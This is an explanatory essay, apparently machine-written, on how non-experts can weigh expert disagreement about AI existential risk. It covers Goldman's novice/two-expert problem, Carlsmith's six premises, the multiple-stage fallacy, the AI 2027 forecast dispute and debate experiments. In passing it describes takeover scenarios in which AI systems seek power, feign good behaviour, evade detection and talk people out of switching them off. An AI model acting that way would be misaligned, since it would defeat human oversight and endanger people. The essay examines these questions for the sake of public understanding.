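# Can non-experts judge the case for AI existential risk? Arguments, expertise and the burden of proof

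## The claim, the disputants and the non-expert's problem

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some researchers who helped build the field think the risk is substantial, while others with the same prizes and comparable careers think it is negligible or unsupported. Most people who listen to them are non-experts, meaning that they don't know enough about AI to decide between rival specialists on their own. What non-experts can reasonably conclude is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, at least as much as for computer science.

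### The claim

Worried researchers usually argue along these lines. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at most intellectual work, and nothing obliges progress to stop at the human level. Engineers do not write the goals of such a system by hand. They train a neural network, a very large mathematical function, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and the goals that emerge may differ from the ones they intended. If the system plans, persuades and does science better than people, and pursues something its makers did not want, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. People would then lose control of the future, and might not survive the loss. Asked how a machine could do so much harm, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos a system could cause merely by talking to people,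 according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

### Where the disputants stand in late 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares hold the starkest position. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nearly states their full claim. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) adds the qualification that the builders use present methods, and reports that Yudkowsky rejects "a polite percentage". The claim is conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will build superhuman AI this way.

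Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, does give percentages. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked him about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% would be a very foolish one, but he added that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing. He thus endorsed Coxon's figure as reasonable without deriving it. He was firmer about timing. According to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come in ten years or less.

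Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also among the worried researchers. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and he has compared the present course to playing Russian roulette with humanity. The warnings that International Business Times collects from him contain no percentage, and there is no sign that he meant the roulette comparison as a numerical estimate.

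Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, but he disagrees with both of them and has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, that AI advances gradually across many fields and so cannot suddenly produce an all-powerful machine, and that with proper safety standards its development would be safer than building jet aircraft. At Sciences Po in Paris in September, he also said that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence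 humaine* (2026).

LeCun and Yudkowsky contradict each other less on this last point than their tone suggests. Someone could accept both that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone and that present methods will never produce it. They do disagree about whether such a system could arrive suddenly and whether ordinary safety engineering would be enough to control it.

### Why the numbers do not line up

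People in this debate often ask one another for a "p(doom)", an informal term for their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. The answers are all percentages, but they can cover different periods and different events, as Hinton's do. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues cited him in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (October 2025) as putting extinction at 10–20% within three decades. His September 2026 figure of 10% covers a single decade. If the risk were spread evenly over time, that would come to about 27% over thirty years, which is higher than the earlier estimate. He has also given 10–20% for "catastrophic harm", a broader category than extinction, and called that figure a gut feeling, as NDTV Profit reports in *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

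The same article contrasts Hinton's figure with one from Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train AI models. Huang puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%. Both men could be right if the danger comes in the 2030s.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its dates. Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim a 95% chance of being true, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone builds such a system in the next ten years. That reader's probability of catastrophe by that route is 9.5%, close to Hinton's number. A second reader might accept the same conditional, agree with LeCun about language models, and end up near zero. Readers therefore can't tell from "everyone dies", "10%" and "zero concerns" alone how much the speakers disagree about any one question.

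### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the listener's predicament its usual name, the novice/two-expert problem. Two people regarded as experts make incompatible claims, and the novice, Goldman's word for a non-expert, wants to know whether trusting one more than the other can be justified. Goldman stipulates that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to judge. His standard is fairly modest, since the novice needs only good grounds for giving one view more credence than the other, not for accepting either outright.

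Novices cannot judge experts by comparing what each one says with their own beliefs about the subject, because they either have no opinions in the field or rightly lack the confidence to use them to decide between experts. Experts can judge one another this way. Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher the idea of calibration, in which a scientist rates a colleague by checking the colleague's claims against her own views, or by relying on third parties she has already rated that way. LeCun, for example, has his own opinions about what neural networks can learn and can mark Hinton down where they differ. Hinton can do the same to LeCun, so calibration does not settle their dispute, but it gives each of them a starting point. The novice's position is closer to that of a juror who did not see the crime and has to ask which of two eyewitnesses was really present and whose eyesight is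 good.

A general habit of trust does not help either. Some philosophers hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this principle would by default entitle the novice to believe each expert, but that nobody can be entitled to believe both once it is clear that their claims conflict.

John Hardwig (1985) takes a less hopeful view of lay trust in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argues that a layman may not have done the inquiry behind an expert's belief, may lack the competence to do it, and may be unable to assess the evidence or even understand it. The layman can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the layman's belief rational, and that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. He says scientists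 depend on each other in the same way, and gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

In later work Hardwig described trust of this kind as "blind". Goldman takes the word to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. That reading seems too strong for the 1985 paper, where Hardwig explicitly calls the layman's belief rationally justified. The layman is blind to the evidence for the claim, but may still see why this expert deserves a hearing. Hardwig's defence of deference, which means adopting an expert's view because it is the expert's, works best when the experts agree. In the dispute over AI they are divided, and no ranking of them breaks the tie. Hardwig concedes that in such cases the layman has no method, and must either suspend belief or form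 one on an "admittedly nonrational basis".

Goldman's answer is that a novice who lacks both experts' reasons may still have reasons for thinking that one of them is better supported. He lists five places to look:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from further experts, which in the case of AI includes surveys of researchers;
- appraisals of the rivals by other experts, including formal credentials;
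- evidence of interests and biases;
- the rivals' past track records.

He does not claim that the list is complete, and he gives no rule for combining its items. He thinks track records may be the best of them, when a novice can get them. Some of the others give little help in this dispute. The Turing Award does not distinguish LeCun from Hinton and Bengio, since all three hold it. The disputants' interests are hard to weigh, even though they are easy to find. Hinton says Huang wants to sell more chips, and LeCun, who now heads a company built around a rival to language models, accuses Anthropic's leadership of making a show of ethics.

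Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that Goldman assumes a competent and unbiased novice. Drawing on psychological research, they note that people do use checks like his five, but that they also judge messages by what they already believe, and that whole groups depart from good practice in systematic ways. The objection doesn't undermine the list as advice, but it means that a non-expert who follows it conscientiously may still rely on prior convictions at each step.

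### Credence and likelihood ratios

To say how far a piece of evidence should move someone, it helps to treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain today, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees her neighbour leave with an umbrella. From experience she knows that he takes it on 80% of the days when it rains and on 20% of the days when it stays dry. The umbrella is therefore four times as probable if rain is coming as it is if rain is not coming, and this number, four, is the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds she started with:

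new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Her odds go from 1:4 to 4:4, so her credence in rain is now 50%. If she had started at 1%, in a dry month, seeing the same umbrella would have raised it only to about 4%. And if the neighbour carried an umbrella every day, whatever the sky looked like, the ratio would be one and she should not change her mind.

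Goldman treats an expert's opinion as evidence of this kind. For a listener who cannot check Hinton's reasoning, his alarm is evidence to the extent that he would be more likely to feel it if the danger were real than if it were not. The same test applies to LeCun's calm. A denial from an executive who would deny the danger in either case is not evidence. But nobody has watched Hinton or LeCun through a long run of AI catastrophes and near misses, as the woman has watched her neighbour, so a listener has to judge what ratio to assign them. Two careful listeners may also start from very different odds, in which case they will still disagree widely after hearing the same testimony.

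### True, believable, worth acting on

Arguments about AI risk often mix up three questions: whether the claim is true, whether a given person is justified in believing it, and whether anyone should act on it. The truth of the claim depends on what future systems turn out to do. Whether someone is justified in believing it depends on the reasons that person has, and a person can have good reasons for a false belief. Hardwig accepts this, since even the best experts are sometimes wrong. Huang was attacking the reasons when he said of Hinton's warning that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (quoted in Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). If he is right, nobody should repeat the 10% as a research finding, but that would not show that the danger is small. People who argue over the burden of proof, meaning who must give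 reasons and how strong these must be, may be talking about either belief or action.

Whether to act on a risk depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If you were told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, Hinton said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". Common Dreams, in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, quotes him adding that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious. Someone who refuses to board can still believe that the bus will probably arrive. The example is easier than the real decision in one respect, because little is lost by missing a bus. Hinton, who says he is no doomster, thinks AI could lead to "a wonderful future", according to the Romanian report *Poate că ne-ar fi fost mai bine fără IA* by Știrile ProTV, and on that view refusing to board could mean giving up a great deal.

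## Checking the argument yourself

The arguments themselves are the first source of evidence on Goldman's list, and a non-expert can check some of what they contain. Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which a novice cannot verify from personal knowledge, and exoteric ones, which lie outside the field and which a novice may be able to verify, either at once or later. He adds that a statement can be esoteric because the novice doesn't know the vocabulary, or because the novice understands every word but cannot tell whether the statement is true. Much of the case for AI risk is esoteric in the second way. For example, people can easily understand the sentence "It is hard to give an AI system the goals you want" without having any evidence for or against it.

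### Carlsmith's six premises

Most versions of the case combine several kinds of claim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) separated them into six premises and gave each a probability, so that readers can see where they disagree with him. The premises concern AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. Their plans use a picture of the world accurate enough to include what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

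The table gives his premises in shortened form with his original probabilities. The last column applies Goldman's distinction.

| By 2070: | Probability | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Esoteric now, exoteric once it has happened |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Largely exoteric |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Esoteric |
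| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Mixed |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Mixed, and no single field covers it |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Largely exoteric |

Each probability is an estimate of how likely a premise is if the premises above it are true. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

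Outsiders can judge the incentives fairly well. Companies want software that finishes long tasks unsupervised, and people can see why without knowing how a neural network works. Carlsmith leaves open a more technical doubt here, which is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without containing anything that plans or understands its own situation. Judging the final premise takes very little computer science. It depends on what a person values and on what the AI systems would do with the world once they controlled it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

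Readers can also compare the trillion-dollar threshold with past disasters. Carlsmith equates it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. People were still in charge after losses far above the threshold, so the argument depends heavily on the step from expensive damage to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith agrees is very big. He does not take comfort from past disasters because a capable system in pursuit of power, unlike nuclear contamination, would try to stop people from cleaning up the problem.

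A non-expert can do much less to check the alignment premise, number 3 in the table. Carlsmith shares the usual worry that training for good scores may produce goals nobody intended. But he also says that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that a system would need a particular pattern of incentives before it pretended to be better behaved than it is, and would then have to escape detection. Anyone can follow these considerations, but judging how much weight each deserves takes experience with the systems, and Carlsmith himself finds it hard. LeCun in effect denies this premise when he says that proper safety standards will be enough, so one of the main disputes between worried and sceptical researchers is about the premise that outsiders are least able to judge.

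Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that reach the same end without satisfying every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change has a new total but no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which of them had moved.

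The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose one reader accepts everything in the table except the two figures of 40%, for alignment and for disempowerment, and raises both to 80%. The result is 21%. Another reader lowers both to 10% and gets 0.3%, although the two readers agree about the other four premises. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate drifts between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The exercise is therefore a poor way to get a number, but it helps readers find which premise they disagree about and consider whether they are qualified to judge it.

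### The multiple-stage fallacy

Almost any outcome can look unlikely if you break it into enough steps and multiply their probabilities. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all coming true. Yudkowsky thinks people fool themselves this way so often that he named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing the stages that lead to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number.

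The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee in 2016 and gave him at most a 50% chance at each of the later ones. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two (0.50 × 0.50), while prediction markets, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, put his chances at 75%. Silver may have been right to think the nomination improbable at the start. His mistake was probably to estimate the last stages from what he knew then, without accounting for what he would learn about Trump if Trump passed the first four. Yudkowsky's first complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters often multiply unconditional probabilities when they need to multiply conditional ones.

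Carlsmith knew of this objection and lists its three parts. Readers may fail to consider how the truth of earlier premises would affect the probability of later ones. They may be reluctant to call anything very probable, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. He grants this last point and treats his estimate as a lower bound. To test whether the number of steps was driving the result, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original estimate. This is weak reassurance, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent between versions and was by then used to thinking in six steps. How to divide the argument into premises is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground with different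 claims, including that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use.

The objection does not show that multiplying is wrong. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work, and Yudkowsky cited his estimate as a bad case of the fallacy. In a reply appended to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman answered that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps. If so, multiplying them follows the rules of probability, and a critic has to say which number is too low. Carlsmith adds that squeezing an argument into few premises can hide the conditions it depends on. Someone who just says "10%" has taken a position on all the questions in the table without showing what it is.

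*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. A writer who wants a high probability can list alternative routes to disaster instead of necessary steps. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one happens, and if each figure is a little too high, the total will be much too high. Hinton's engineered viruses, cyberattacks and manipulative talk are a short list of this kind, though he did not multiply any probabilities.

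Before judging the figure for disempowerment, a non-expert can apply the objection by imagining a world where companies have built these systems, released some that they could not make safe, and watched them do a trillion dollars of damage. Governments in that world have already had warnings and failed to act on them well enough. A reader who then thinks 40% is too low, or too high because people would surely be alarmed by then, has formed their own opinion, and it is more about politics than computing.

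### The same test for arguments against the risk

Sceptics tend to make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where the premises are harder to see. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote out the premises of the arguments they thought most common in the media. Their reconstructions are detailed, but Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, so readers have reason to check that the reconstructions are fair. The paper does not attribute them to any particular critic, so a critic can disown them.

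According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects would then draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Non-experts can check nearly all of these claims, since anyone can look up which laws a legislature has passed. Swoboda and colleagues answer that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, and that ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than fear does. Their examples are mostly American and from 2023 and 2024, and they concede that there could be some trade-offs. Even without the examples, a reader can see a larger problem, which is that the premises of the distraction argument could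 all be true without AI being safe, and they contradict nothing in Carlsmith's table.

A reader can check the argument from human frailty in much the same way. Its proponents hold that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice and bad judgement. Since those failings are worth working on anyway, they see little need to devote much effort to scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues object that people can work on both, and that they may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. They also question whether every route to catastrophe involves a human failing. A defender can reply that it does if any careless decision by anyone counts as a failing, but then the claim is true of every technology and doesn't help anyone assess AI in particular. Both objections are matters of logic, so a reader can check them without knowing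 anything about AI.

The checkpoints argument does bear on whether the catastrophe would happen. For a superintelligence to threaten humanity, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Yudkowsky's warning about Carlsmith's list of stages applies equally to this one. If people have already built the system and handed over the economy, they have been bad at stopping, so they are less likely to stop at the next point than we would estimate today.

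Swoboda and colleagues attack the later checkpoints in a different way. They borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and reason that such a system could copy itself, break into computer networks and talk people out of switching it off. This reasoning is hard to reject if one accepts the definition, but a sceptic would question whether any real system will fit it, and that question is esoteric. Their case is stronger for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, because stopping there would require people to recognise the danger in time and then cooperate. Anyone can verify their observation that no AI lab joined the pause requested in 2023, although one declined request is weak evidence of what companies would do if the danger were plainer.

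LeCun's claim that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence is a separate argument. If he is right, Carlsmith's probability for the first premise should be lower, at least for the near future, and the figures in the rest of the table would fall with it. Readers who find the three popular arguments weak have therefore not yet dealt with the technical case for scepticism, which they are least able to check.

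### A forecast that most readers could not check

Numbers and graphs do not always make an argument easier for outsiders to examine. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, published by the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Research supplements and simulation code supported the scenario. They included a forecast of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, a system able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined that forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

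The forecast relies on a measure called the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. In one version of the model the horizon begins at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The description sounds harmless, but the doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

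4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The total never passes 45 months, however many doublings one adds, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point whatever its starting value was. As titotal observes, the curve would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years. The critique's author accepts that an equation that eventually breaks down can serve as an approximation over a short period. But then the choice of this particular curve needs support, and the forecasters, who gave it about 40% of their probability, had offered little.

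The write-up also differed from the code. In the write-up, the forecasters' preferred method began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The simulation instead used the forecasters' own estimates of the date, which differed considerably from the curve's. (In the first version of the critique, titotal called this a falsehood, but later apologised on finding that a table in the write-up did contain the estimates.) Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, confirmed that a graph the project's members had shared as a picture of the forecast did not come from the model.

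Most readers could not have noticed the problem. The write-up contained almost no equations, and anyone can understand "each successive doubling takes 10% less time" without seeing what it implies. The project said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some of them saw only parts. Even running the code was not enough to find every problem. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, was written by someone who had run it and had set the probability of the odd curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but the response lists several other problems that its author had missed. This gives some support to people who call for peer review of such work. A careful lay reader could, however, have found a footnote on the project's website explaining that 2027 was not the median for any of the authors, meaning the year by which they thought superintelligence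 as likely as not.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, promised corrections and paid a $500 reward, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and their model the best available. According to their longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one of the medians from August 2027 to November 2029. The main correction that came from titotal alone accounted for about nine months, according to the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomed the critique but thought that titotal in several places demanded too close a match with past data.

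Part of the remaining dispute is whether forecasters should model effects for which they have hardly any data. To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that could all be said to fit METR's figures, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data points. Their predicted arrival dates for superhuman coders range from less than a year away to never. This range undermines the view that 2027 was a measured result, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, because that argument has a deadline of 2070 and the date affects mainly its first premise.

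### Judging the arguers

People who could not read the code could still see that titotal had made specific accusations about it, that the forecasters had admitted several of them, and that the forecast had changed as a result. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes learn from an exchange like this, and he calls what the novice gains indirect argumentative justification. The novice infers from the way two experts argue that one of them knows more about the question, and is therefore more likely to be right. In direct justification, the novice believes a conclusion because they can see for themselves that the premises are true and support it.

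Goldman suggests that a listener who can't tell whether a rebuttal is sound can still notice which expert offers one. If one expert has an apparent rebuttal whenever the other presents evidence, and the other has none in return, a good explanation is that the first expert has more information or uses it better. Goldman calls this pattern an indicator, not proof. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters and coached witnesses give those too.

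The *AI 2027* dispute shows a weakness in his test. Lifland and Kokotajlo publicly conceded errors, so they lose on a simple count of unanswered points. If they had replied confidently to every accusation, an audience unable to read the code might have called the exchange a draw. Listeners who keep score this way will penalise candour. And although the concessions are good evidence that titotal understood the *AI 2027* model, they are hardly evidence about the future of AI, in which titotal claims no expertise.

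The difficulty is more basic with Hinton and LeCun, because the public mostly hears them one at a time, in interviews and reports of speeches. Goldman's test requires an exchange in which each side has to answer the other. A novice who knows the experts' reasons only from short press accounts has almost nothing to apply the test to.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people judge when they do get such an exchange. Two people read a long story and defended different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the story questioned both, saw the passages they chose to quote, and picked an answer. The judges were right 84% of the time. In a comparison condition, which is rather like watching a single interview, each judge heard only one expert, who argued for the correct answer in half the cases and for a wrong one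 in the rest. Accuracy fell to 74%.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who had not seen the text were 88% accurate after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. For weaker language models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a topic closer to a public controversy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where people judged factual claims about Covid-19. People were more accurate after hearing two opposed AI debaters than after hearing one AI adviser, but those who already held mainstream views gained more from debate than sceptics did.

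These results support Goldman's hope that listeners can learn from an argument between people who know more than they do, and they are a reason to prefer a real exchange to separate interviews. But the questions were much easier than the one about AI risk. Both debaters had read the whole story, so if one misrepresented a scene, the other could quote the lines that settled the matter, and the judge could read them. Hinton and LeCun have no such text to quote about what an AI system will do in 2035. They also disagree about what would count as evidence, for instance about whether the behaviour of today's language models is evidence about later systems, whereas everyone in the experiments agreed that the evidence was in the story.

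The researchers could measure accuracy only because they already knew which claims were true or false, including the claims about Covid-19. Audiences also change their minds after public debates on AI risk, but there is no established answer to check their views against, so the size of the shift does not show whether they moved towards the truth.

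## Whether finding an argument convincing is evidence for it

People who cannot check an argument's premises still notice whether it convinces them, and they usually take this as a reason to believe the conclusion. Scott Alexander, a blogger who now writes about AI risk, argued in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) that it is often no reason at all. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had fallen for it. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times as he read further.

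He escaped by reading other cranks. In the version of the essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalls that some were almost as clever as Velikovsky, and that each seemed to prove a theory incompatible with the rest. Noah's Flood could not be a distorted memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since all the theories had convinced him, he decided he was gullible in this field. He now believes the professors of archaeology. If someone gives him a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this habit epistemic learned helplessness.

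He defends it using the likelihood ratio. If a false argument is as likely to convince him as a true one, the ratio is one, and he should keep the credence he started with.

### How far to move

Most readers can probably do a little better than that. Suppose a reader gives an unfamiliar claim a 1% chance of being true and then reads a skilful case for it. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that the case will convince her. If it is false, there is still a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, and her odds change as follows:

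1:99 × 1.8 = 1.8:99, or about 1.8%

The reader in this example can find no mistake in the book she has just finished, but she should still think its conclusion is about 98% likely to be false. The table compares her with other readers. All of them have a 90% chance of finding a true case convincing, and they differ only in how likely they are to find a false one convincing.

| Chance that a skilful case for a false claim convinces the reader | Likelihood ratio | Credence after starting at 1% | Credence after starting at 10% |
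|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 48% | 91% |

Getting better at recognising true arguments would hardly help her, because even a perfect score would raise the ratio only from 1.8 to 2. She would gain much more by learning to resist false ones. For her, finding an argument unconvincing is also stronger evidence than finding one convincing. If she reads the book and remains unconvinced, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2, and her odds fall by a factor of five.

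She can make up the difference by reading more only if her mistakes about each chapter are independent. If they were, five convincing chapters with a ratio of 1.8 each would together multiply her odds by about 19 and take her from 1% to 16%. But when she accepts all five because she doesn't know what an expert would object to, her mistakes share a cause, so the ratios can't simply be multiplied.

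The 90% and the 50% are invented, and nobody knows the true figures for arguments about AI. A reader can get a rough idea of her own figures by reading rival cases that cannot all be right, as Alexander did. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about whether superhuman AI could arrive suddenly, so someone who finds both convincing on that point has been convinced by at least one false case. Another guide is the debate experiments by Michael and colleagues, in which judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one expert. If their errors fell evenly on both answers, those results give ratios of about 5 and a little under 3. People listening to an interview about AI, with no text to check it against, probably do worse.

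### What a strict policy would block

Alexander says he will not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the clever argument is right. This goes further than his reasoning allows, because a likelihood ratio of one leaves a credence of 1% at 1% rather than reducing it to zero.

The usual reply to Alexander is that a person who followed the policy strictly could never learn an unfamiliar truth from an argument. They would have to wait until the people they defer to had accepted it, and if those people followed the same policy, nobody would ever accept it. He agrees with much of this. He notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, so the policy preserves whatever a person's neighbours already believe. He is glad that some people never adopt it. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover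 that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

He thinks that letting arguments change your beliefs is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, or at least the last skill they should learn. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when he meets notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The people he knows who take ideas most seriously are also the cleverest, and he suspects that anyone less clever who tried it would soon get into trouble. But his own experience suggests that the protection comes from knowing the subject rather than from being clever. Velikovsky's arguments fooled him because he knew little about the ancient Near East, and a historian of ordinary ability would have been safer.

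The policy is also harder to apply to AI. Alexander could fall back on the professors because they agreed with one another, but experts disagree about AI risk. A non-expert who ignores every argument about it will keep the credence they started with, so someone who began by trusting Hinton will stay at 10% as firmly as someone who began by trusting LeCun will stay near zero. Learned helplessness therefore doesn't in itself support scepticism about AI risk, although people can use it that way.

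Alexander does not apply it to AI risk. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he puts his own probability of catastrophe at under 25%. He describes how non-experts, himself included, treat other alarming claims, such as that falling sperm counts will end natural conception or that the death of insects will destabilise the biosphere. They cannot read the whole debate, so they set the claim aside and wait for firmer evidence. He thinks this habit has saved societies dozens of times from drastic upheaval over disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a response proportionate to the predictions would have been far worse. But the same habit left countries unprepared for Covid-19 while the virus was still confined to China.

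On this view, a worried researcher has to explain why a sensible person should not ignore the AI risk argument. Presenting a good argument is not enough, since the insect and sperm-count alarms have good arguments too. Alexander offers no rule for telling the cases apart, only "practical wisdom". He imagines a critic pointing out that he met the AI argument in his twenties, when everyone wants a crusade, and has had no room for another cause since.

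### Persuasive skill and truth

Researchers can test whether false arguments convince people as well as true ones if they choose a subject where the answer is known. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between those effects could be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus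 3.84 out of 5).

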